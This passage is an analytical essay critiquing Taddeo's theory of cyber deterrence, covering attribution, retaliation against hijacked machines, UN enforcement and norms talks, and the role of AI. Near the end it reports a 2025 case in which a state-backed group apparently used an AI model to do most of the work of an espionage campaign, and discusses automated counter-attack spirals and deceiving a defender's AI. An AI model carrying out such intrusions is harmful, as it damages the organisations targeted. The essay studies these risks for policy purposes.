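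It would work better against a machine that was hard to replace, such as a server the attacker uses to control many others. But attackers hide those servers best. *Fifty Shades of Darknet* (2026), a study of an anonymity network called I2P, finds that an operator using a hidden node there need not fear technical attribution, and recommends studying attackers' behaviour, such as their choice of targets and tools. Machines that are easy to find tend to be expendable. The attackers of Estonia had a million or more, so losing one would have made almost no difference to them.

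Taddeo's theory works better if the strike also ends the attack. If the defender's 0.72 chance of finding and hitting the machine is also its chance of stopping the attack before the attacker gains anything, the expected gain falls from 10 to 2.8. That is less than the expected loss of 3.6, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. This may be the best way to understand "prevailing". But most of the deterrent effect now comes from denying the attacker its gain, which makes this a form of defence. An attacker who expected it would be deterred from the first attack as well as the next.

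It also explains the awkward footnote. Taddeo can consistently say that retaliation requires attribution and propose retaliation without attribution only if the word has two meanings: punishing the attacker in the older theory, and damaging the system the attack came from in hers.

### Striking someone else's machine

Taddeo writes that target identification gives the defender "a justifiable target for retaliation". This is probably true if the attacking machine belongs to the attacker. But the attacker might have hijacked it from someone in another country who doesn't know it is being used in an attack.

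Disabling the dentist's computer for an hour to stop a serious attack seems defensible if nothing gentler would work. Damaging it to demonstrate resolve is much harder to defend, because that harms the dentist to teach somebody else a lesson. The dentist's government may also see the strike as an attack on its territory. Taddeo wants international rules on which targets are legitimate, but her theory can't justify targeting the source of an attack until such rules exist.

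A victim can punish an unknown attacker without hitting anyone's machine. Nye notes that it can publish the attacker's code so that everyone repairs the flaw the code exploits. The attacker then loses what it invested in the flaw, and previously unknown flaws can be expensive. If the flaw were worth 15 to the attacker in the example and the victim had the same 0.72 chance of exposing it, the expected loss would be 10.8, just enough to deter. This wouldn't work against an attack that only floods a website, since that needs no secret flaw.

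The 2019 article *Beyond Punishment* raises a broader objection, that people use scepticism about cyber deterrence to justify unilateral, punitive and even pre-emptive action. Taddeo does not justify pre-emptive action, since she proposes retaliation only against an attack that is already under way. But under her theory a defender deters no one until it has retaliated, which gives governments a reason to retaliate often.

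### Other ways to deter

Several writers think Taddeo gave up on the older ideas too soon. Nye treats attribution as a matter of degree. A government can combine computer forensics with spies and other intelligence, and although an attacker can deny involvement, it never knows how convincing its denial was. Convincing the public is harder. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, many technical experts doubted the US government's accusation until a leak suggested that American spies had been inside North Korean networks. The government lost a secret source as a result of the leak.

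Nye also counts two means of deterrence besides punishment and denial. One is entanglement, where an attack would hurt the attacker because the two economies depend on each other. China would suffer if it wrecked the American economy by shutting down the power grid, even if nobody traced the attack. The other is norms, because breaking them can damage a state's reputation, though only if others have some idea who did it. Nye thinks whether to call these deterrence is mainly a matter of words, though purists may not want to.

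Retaliation needn't be digital either. The United States indicted five Chinese army officers for commercial hacking in 2014 and threatened sanctions in 2015. That September, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets online for economic advantage. Nye says only that China changed its declared policy and perhaps its behaviour. Even so, this is better evidence for deterrence than any Taddeo offers for striking the source of an attack, and the American response depended on attribution.

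Blagden (2020), in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*, argues that a defender may not need to know the attacker's identity. An attacker who wants to change a state's behaviour has to reveal what change it wants, and therefore something it values, which the victim can threaten. Iran could not be sure whether the United States, Israel or one of their allies had launched Stuxnet, but all of them cared about the security of America's partners in the Middle East.

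Blagden's approach is ingenious, and it solves the problem that defeats target identification in the example, because the defender threatens something the attacker cares about. But it is harder to justify morally, because the defender might punish whole countries that had nothing to do with the attack, whereas Taddeo's defender might damage an innocent person's computer that at least took part in it. Blagden acknowledges this risk, and the risk that a third state will stage an attack to get two rivals to fight. His argument also doesn't cover people who hack purely for money, since they aren't asking anyone to change their behaviour.

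The special issue that Taddeo introduced contains plenty of disagreement with her. It opens with Ryan's survey of five kinds of cyber deterrence, a broader range than her own. Lawson (2018), in *Deterrence in cyberspace*, agrees that both denial and punishment are particularly difficult online, but still considers deterrence valid and essential to strategic stability. Lonsdale thinks the attribution problem has been "oversold somewhat", because intelligence is improving and the perpetrators of large attacks find it hard to stay anonymous. He wants states to plan how to fight and win if deterrence fails, combining defences, cyberattacks and conventional force, with defences taking priority in limiting damage.

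Lonsdale takes this approach from Cold War nuclear strategists, some of whom wanted the United States to be able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Taddeo wants to abandon Cold War analogies altogether, but her shift from threatening to prevailing has a precedent in the deterrence theory she rejects.

### What recent attacks suggest

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza offer a rough test of whether retaliation deters further attacks. Pijpers and Arnold (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence*, report that non-state groups carried out over 90% of the 3,500 cyberattacks that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They found that in both wars, such groups' attacks fed cycles of retaliation and escalation and failed to establish effective deterrence. This counts against Taddeo's view, though not decisively, because deterrence had already failed once the wars began, and many of these groups were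 fighting for a cause and had little to lose. Pijpers and Arnold still think cyber operations can have deterrent effects, but they think new terms are needed to describe those effects.

In *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* (RUSI, August 2025), Louise Marie Hurel and Gareth Mott find it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced the number or severity of attacks. They recommend combining prevention and response across all areas of policy, with measures that build up over time and are tailored to each case. Like Taddeo, they see deterrence as cumulative, but they include prevention, which she leaves out.

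Governments also don't always use the attribution they have. A ransomware attack in 2025 shut Jaguar Land Rover's factories for five weeks and cost an estimated £2 billion. According to RUSI's *Speaking Without Escalating*, the British government did not publicly say who was responsible, despite technical confidence about the criminals involved.

Even public attribution may not be enough to deter attackers. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (November 2026) that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea had reason to expect the blame, since the United States had publicly blamed it for the 2014 attack on Sony. The theft shows that identifying an attacker can leave the harder problem of finding a punishment the attacker minds. It doesn't show that deterrence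 never works, because, as Blagden points out, nobody can count the attacks that deterrence prevented. Entanglement is little help, because North Korea has few ties to the world economy, and a thief who only wants money reveals no political aim to threaten. That leaves better defences, which would work against any thief but which Taddeo's theory omits.

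## International norms, AI and the fear of a cyber arms race, 2018 to 2026

Taddeo never expected retaliation alone to bring stability. In her introduction to the special issue, she warns that cyberattacks are becoming faster, more automated and more widely distributed, which reduces people's control over them. A state that retaliates may cause damage it did not foresee, respond disproportionately or provoke a stronger attack. Under her theory of deterrence, the defender should retaliate, but the theory does not specify when to stop. She therefore wants binding norms, meaning agreed rules on what states may do in cyberspace.

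### Who would enforce the rules?

Binding rules need an enforcer, and Taddeo gives it four tasks:

- ensuring that states comply with the norms
- investigating suspected state operations to establish who was responsible
- exposing breaches
- imposing adequate sanctions and punishments

The investigations reintroduce attribution, which she had designed her theory of deterrence to avoid. They are still compatible with the theory, because a victim could disable the attacking machine at once and investigators could then spend months finding out which government was behind it. But the authority would also have to judge the victim, which would have struck back before anyone knew who was responsible.

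Taddeo opposes letting the private sector lead the enforcement of international cyber norms. In 2017, Microsoft proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention", under which governments would promise to spare civilians and an independent body would investigate attacks and publish its evidence. She objects that such a scheme would place too much civil responsibility on companies and create an authority too weak to withstand political pressure from states.

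She is right about sanctions, since no company can punish Russia or the United States. Her objection is weaker when applied to companies investigating and exposing attacks. They own much of the infrastructure that attackers pass through, so they often hold the evidence. A body that only published findings would need credibility more than coercive power.

### The case for the Security Council

Taddeo's own candidate is the UN Security Council. She relies on Article 26 of the United Nations Charter, which she describes as defining the Council's mission. But the article only makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans for regulating armaments, "to be submitted to the Members of the United Nations". Taddeo's quotation omits that last phrase without marking the cut, so it leaves out the members' role in considering the plans. The article does not authorize the Council to investigate attacks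 or punish states.

Other articles of the UN Charter support her case better. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), published by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council, cites Article 34. This article lets the Council investigate any dispute or situation that might cause international friction, which could include a dispute over who launched a cyberattack. If the Council then finds a threat to the peace, it can order measures short of force, such as cutting a country's communications. The Council therefore has legal powers for two of Taddeo's hardest tasks, investigation and sanctions.

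Sanctions through the UN Security Council are vulnerable to a veto, because China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block any Council decision that is not procedural. Taddeo's paper opens with a March 2018 alert in which the US government blamed Russia for attacks on American energy, nuclear, water and aviation systems. Russia could veto any sanctions for those attacks, as could the United States if sanctions were proposed against it for Stuxnet, which it reportedly built with Israel.

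The UN Charter has a partial safeguard that Taddeo does not mention. A party to a dispute must abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and includes the power to investigate. In principle, Russia therefore could not veto an inquiry into a dispute to which it was a party. But the rule does not cover sanctions, which fall under Chapter VII, and it does not stop a permanent member from protecting an ally. The Record's *UN Security Council to debate cybersecurity threats, despite Russian veto* (2024) reported that Russia used its veto that year to disrupt UN investigations into how North Korea's hacking funds its weapons programmes.

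Georgia's experience shows how little the Security Council may do about a cyberattack, even without a vote. In February 2020 Georgia wrote to the Council about a large cyberattack in October 2019 on its government, courts and media. According to Security Council Report, members discussed the attack in a closed session in March and produced no formal outcome. Estonia, Britain and the United States then told the press, on their own behalf, that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia replied that no one had provided any evidence.

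Victims also ask less of the Council than Taddeo's proposal assumes. Albania told the Council in 2022 that it had broken off relations with Iran because of a cyberattack, and Iran has sent letters about Stuxnet. States rarely use such letters to ask the Council to find a threat to the peace, and they have not generally requested a meeting about the incident. The Council has held 23 meetings on technology as a theme since 2016, nearly two-thirds of them informal.

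Taddeo writes that "problems, mistakes, and even failures are to be expected" and must not hinder the process. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about a clumsy investigation or a badly chosen sanction, but it doesn't address the veto, which is part of the Council's design and which the accused state or its ally can use every time.

### A convention on cyber weapons

Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, a political scientist at Cambridge, puts a treaty ahead of an enforcing authority. In *Why the World Needs an International Cyberwar Convention*, her contribution to the special issue, she argues from existing controls on other weapons that states could agree on a convention limiting the use of cyber weapons. Critics say that nobody could verify compliance with such a treaty and that new technology would soon make it obsolete. She replies that negotiators have overcome comparable obstacles in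 other fields of arms control.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also disputes Taddeo's view that attackers have a lasting advantage in cyberspace, arguing that defence dominates. This makes the convention she proposes easier to justify, because a state that can protect itself reasonably well loses little by giving up some weapons and risks less if a rival cheats. If Taddeo is right, a state that keeps the rules is exposed to one that breaks them, so the convention would depend on an enforcer that doesn't exist yet.

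The parallel with older weapons is limited because inspectors can count missiles, while a cyber weapon may be just a few files and knowledge of an unpatched software flaw. A convention governing the use of cyber weapons would not require counting them, but someone would still have to establish who had used one.

### What the UN negotiated after 2017

From 2004 the UN convened small groups of government experts to discuss how states should behave online. The fifth group failed to agree on a report in 2017. The United States had wanted the group to confirm that the law on self-defence, armed conflict and state responsibility applied in cyberspace, but Cuba, Russia and China objected that this would "militarize" cyberspace. Taddeo and Floridi (2018) called for international efforts to resume in their *Nature* article, *Regulate artificial intelligence to avert cyber arms race*.

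The talks resumed in two rival groups. In 2018 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution that set up a sixth expert group and a Russian one that created a working group open to every member state. Both groups agreed reports by consensus in 2021.

The experts got past the 2017 dispute partly through careful wording. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021), they noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict and asked for more study of how and when its principles apply to cyber operations. They referred to self-defence without naming it, as the "inherent right of States to take measures" that the Charter recognises.

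They also elaborated eleven norms that an earlier group had agreed in 2015. For example, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyberattacks, and should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. These norms are close to the "red lines" Taddeo wanted, and they already existed when she wrote. However, the norms are voluntary, and each state decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical.

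Two of the experts' conclusions are directly relevant to her theory of retaliation. They warned that an attack's origin in a country's territory or systems may not be enough to attribute it to that country. Target identification is consistent with this warning as long as the defender doesn't blame a government for the attack. The experts also said that a state should respond to appropriate requests to stop attacks from its territory on another state's critical infrastructure. Asking first is slower than striking and useless if the host government is the attacker, but it is better when the machine belongs to an innocent third party.

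A second open-ended working group ran from 2021 to 2025. Its members adopted the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) by consensus on 11 July 2025. They kept the eleven norms voluntary and non-binding, left proposals for new ones under discussion, and recommended a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, called the consensus a significant breakthrough given how deeply states disagreed, but found that they had weakened the language on implementing the norms.

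The General Assembly endorsed the plan, and the Global Mechanism began work in 2026. Its first session, in March, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would help run its working groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. Delegates adopted the agenda at the first full meeting, on 20–24 July. The chair confirmed that Australia, Egypt, Malaysia and the Netherlands would help run the groups, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. States were still arguing over which outside organisations could attend. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists the two working groups' first meetings for 7–11 December 2026. One group will deal with emerging threats to critical infrastructure, and the other with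 helping countries protect it.

The forum Taddeo feared losing has become permanent, but it performs none of her four tasks. States use it to discuss threats, norms and law, build confidence between governments and help poorer countries improve their defences. The most practical thing it inherited may be a directory of officials whom governments can contact during an incident. By January 2026, 121 states had signed up. When thousands of communication devices exploded in Lebanon in September 2024, Russia, which generally resists a Council role in cyber matters, suggested that Lebanon use the directory to find out what had happened.

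Russia has also become an awkward ally for Taddeo in seeking binding rules. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from the Russian information-security association NAMIB, reports that Russia's delegation pressed for legally binding agreements at the July meeting. Taddeo wants the rules to come with investigations and punishments, and a treaty without them might change little. A treaty's scope could also be a problem. Some governments use "information security" to cover the content people read as well as the computers that carry it, and democracies have good reason to avoid a treaty that could help to justify censorship.

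### Machines that hit back

Artificial intelligence makes Taddeo's argument more urgent but less stable. Her main evidence is the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Seven AI systems competed without human help, each finding and repairing flaws in its own software while looking for flaws in its opponents'. She calls the contest a landmark, and elsewhere writes that defensive AI can already identify an attacking system and retaliate against it.

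The contest showed that software could find, fix and exploit flaws at speed. It did not show that software could identify targets on the open internet, because each system faced six known opponents in a purpose-built arena. None had to work out where an attack came from or whether the machine responsible belonged to a bystander.

Taddeo also warns that an automated system that learns from each exchange may launch increasingly aggressive counter-attacks, until it breaches proportionality and the two sides end up in a physical war. She concludes that this makes deterrence "ever more necessary". But the deterrence she proposes consists of retaliation, which she expects AI to carry out. It could therefore contribute to the escalation it is meant to prevent, so her proposal depends heavily on the norms.

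Automated systems can escalate a conflict even if they aren't designed to be aggressive. Suppose, for illustration, that two systems each try to return exactly the damage they have suffered but overestimate it by 20%. The tenth reply would do about six times as much damage as the initial attack. If both underestimated by 20%, it would do about a tenth as much. A rule of proportionality helps only if the two sides can measure damage, and Taddeo says that the non-physical nature of cyberattacks makes this hard. Ten replies might take machines only minutes, whereas people might take months and have time for a telephone call.

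This is a spiral of attacks, whereas in an arms race rivals build up weapons they may never use. Taddeo and Floridi tend to merge the two in their *Nature* article. They also use weak figures to show that the danger is growing, putting global damage from cyberattacks at $5 billion in 2017 and possibly $6 trillion a year by 2021. That would be a 1,200-fold rise in four years, so the two figures can hardly measure the same thing.

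### Three measures

Taddeo and Floridi propose that governments start by setting legal boundaries between legitimate and illegitimate targets and defining a proportionate response, with NATO and the EU leading until the whole UN can agree. EU law already had criteria for identifying essential services, such as health, energy and water, that governments must protect. Taddeo and Floridi suggest that the same criteria could identify what governments must not attack.

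They also want allies to test AI defences against one another in "sparring" exercises before deploying them, and to tell each other about fatal weaknesses in key systems. This is the most practical measure, because it doesn't need rivals to agree. It could also feed the race they want to prevent, since practising counter-attacks on allies makes a system better at attacking. And if allies tell only each other about a flaw, it remains open everywhere else. Telling the software's maker would protect more people, but also the alliance's opponents.

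Lastly, they want states to agree on how to audit AI-based cyber operations, with ways to raise alerts and correct mistakes, and on a body "with teeth", such as the Security Council, to rule on breaches. Secrecy is as much of an obstacle as the veto, because a government that let foreign auditors examine its cyber weapons would also be showing its rivals how to defend against them.

Taddeo soon became warier of the technology. In *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi argue that AI can improve security but also gives attackers a new target, the AI itself. They think trust in such systems is unwarranted and that people need to keep control over them. This is hard to reconcile with leaving retaliation to a machine, because an attacker who could mislead the defender's AI about the source of an attack could choose whom it retaliates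 against.

### What AI has done to attack and defence

Governments now largely share Taddeo's concern about AI. In the 2025 report, United Nations members agreed that AI creates both weaknesses and security solutions, and that it has made malicious activity easier. According to UNIDIR, delegations including France, Japan and Brazil described AI at the July 2026 meeting as a force multiplier that automates the search for flaws and speeds up operations. These are diplomats' judgements, and they do not establish whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

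DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, gives some evidence that AI can help defenders. The seven finalists' systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted, and tried to repair them. They did not attack each other, as the systems in the 2016 contest had. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11.

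In November 2025 Anthropic, an American AI company, said that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The company estimated that the AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions.

Together, the two cases give only limited support to Taddeo's view that attack keeps the advantage. AI lets attackers use fewer resources, which fits her expectation that attacks will persist. But attackers and defenders search the same program for flaws, and the result depends on who finds a flaw first and how quickly users install the repair. Many users are slow, which favours attackers. This is a reason to speed up repairs, which are a form of defence, and neither case shows that retaliation would work better. Both cases date from 2025, and models have improved a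 great deal since.

The Anthropic case also counts against her dismissal of private bodies. The company could see the attackers using its model, so it traced the operation, closed their accounts, warned victims and published its findings. It thus carried out investigation and exposure, two of the four tasks that Taddeo reserves for a political authority. It imposed no sanction on China, which supports the stronger half of her objection. Relying on such companies also leaves a gap, because attackers can run a freely available model on their own machines, where no company monitors its use.

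### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend deterrence from cyberattacks to the development of AI. They argue that states can deter one another from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If one state made a bid for dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and then, if those failed, through physical strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Taddeo's three papers predate this proposal, but her objections to deterrence theory are a useful test of it.

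Attribution is easier here in one respect, because a large data centre is hard to hide and its owner is usually known. It is also so valuable that its owner would mind losing it far more than an attacker minds losing a hijacked machine. But the saboteur still has to tell a bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial research, which may use the same buildings and chips. Attribution is no easier for the sabotaged state, which may not know which rival was responsible, or whether its project failed because of an attack or a fault.

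Threatening cyber sabotage is harder to signal than threatening a missile strike, because a rival that learns how the saboteur would get into its systems can fix the vulnerability. A missile still works when its target knows about it.

That makes escalation the most serious objection. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war that deterrence exists to prevent, so a leader might doubt that the bombing would ever happen. The sabotage would also come before any attack, whereas in Taddeo's theory the defender strikes only at an attack already under way. Both sides would need to know in advance which projects are forbidden, how a rival may respond and when it must stop. Taddeo asked for such red lines and limits of proportion in 2018, and the states would have to agree on them without an enforcer.
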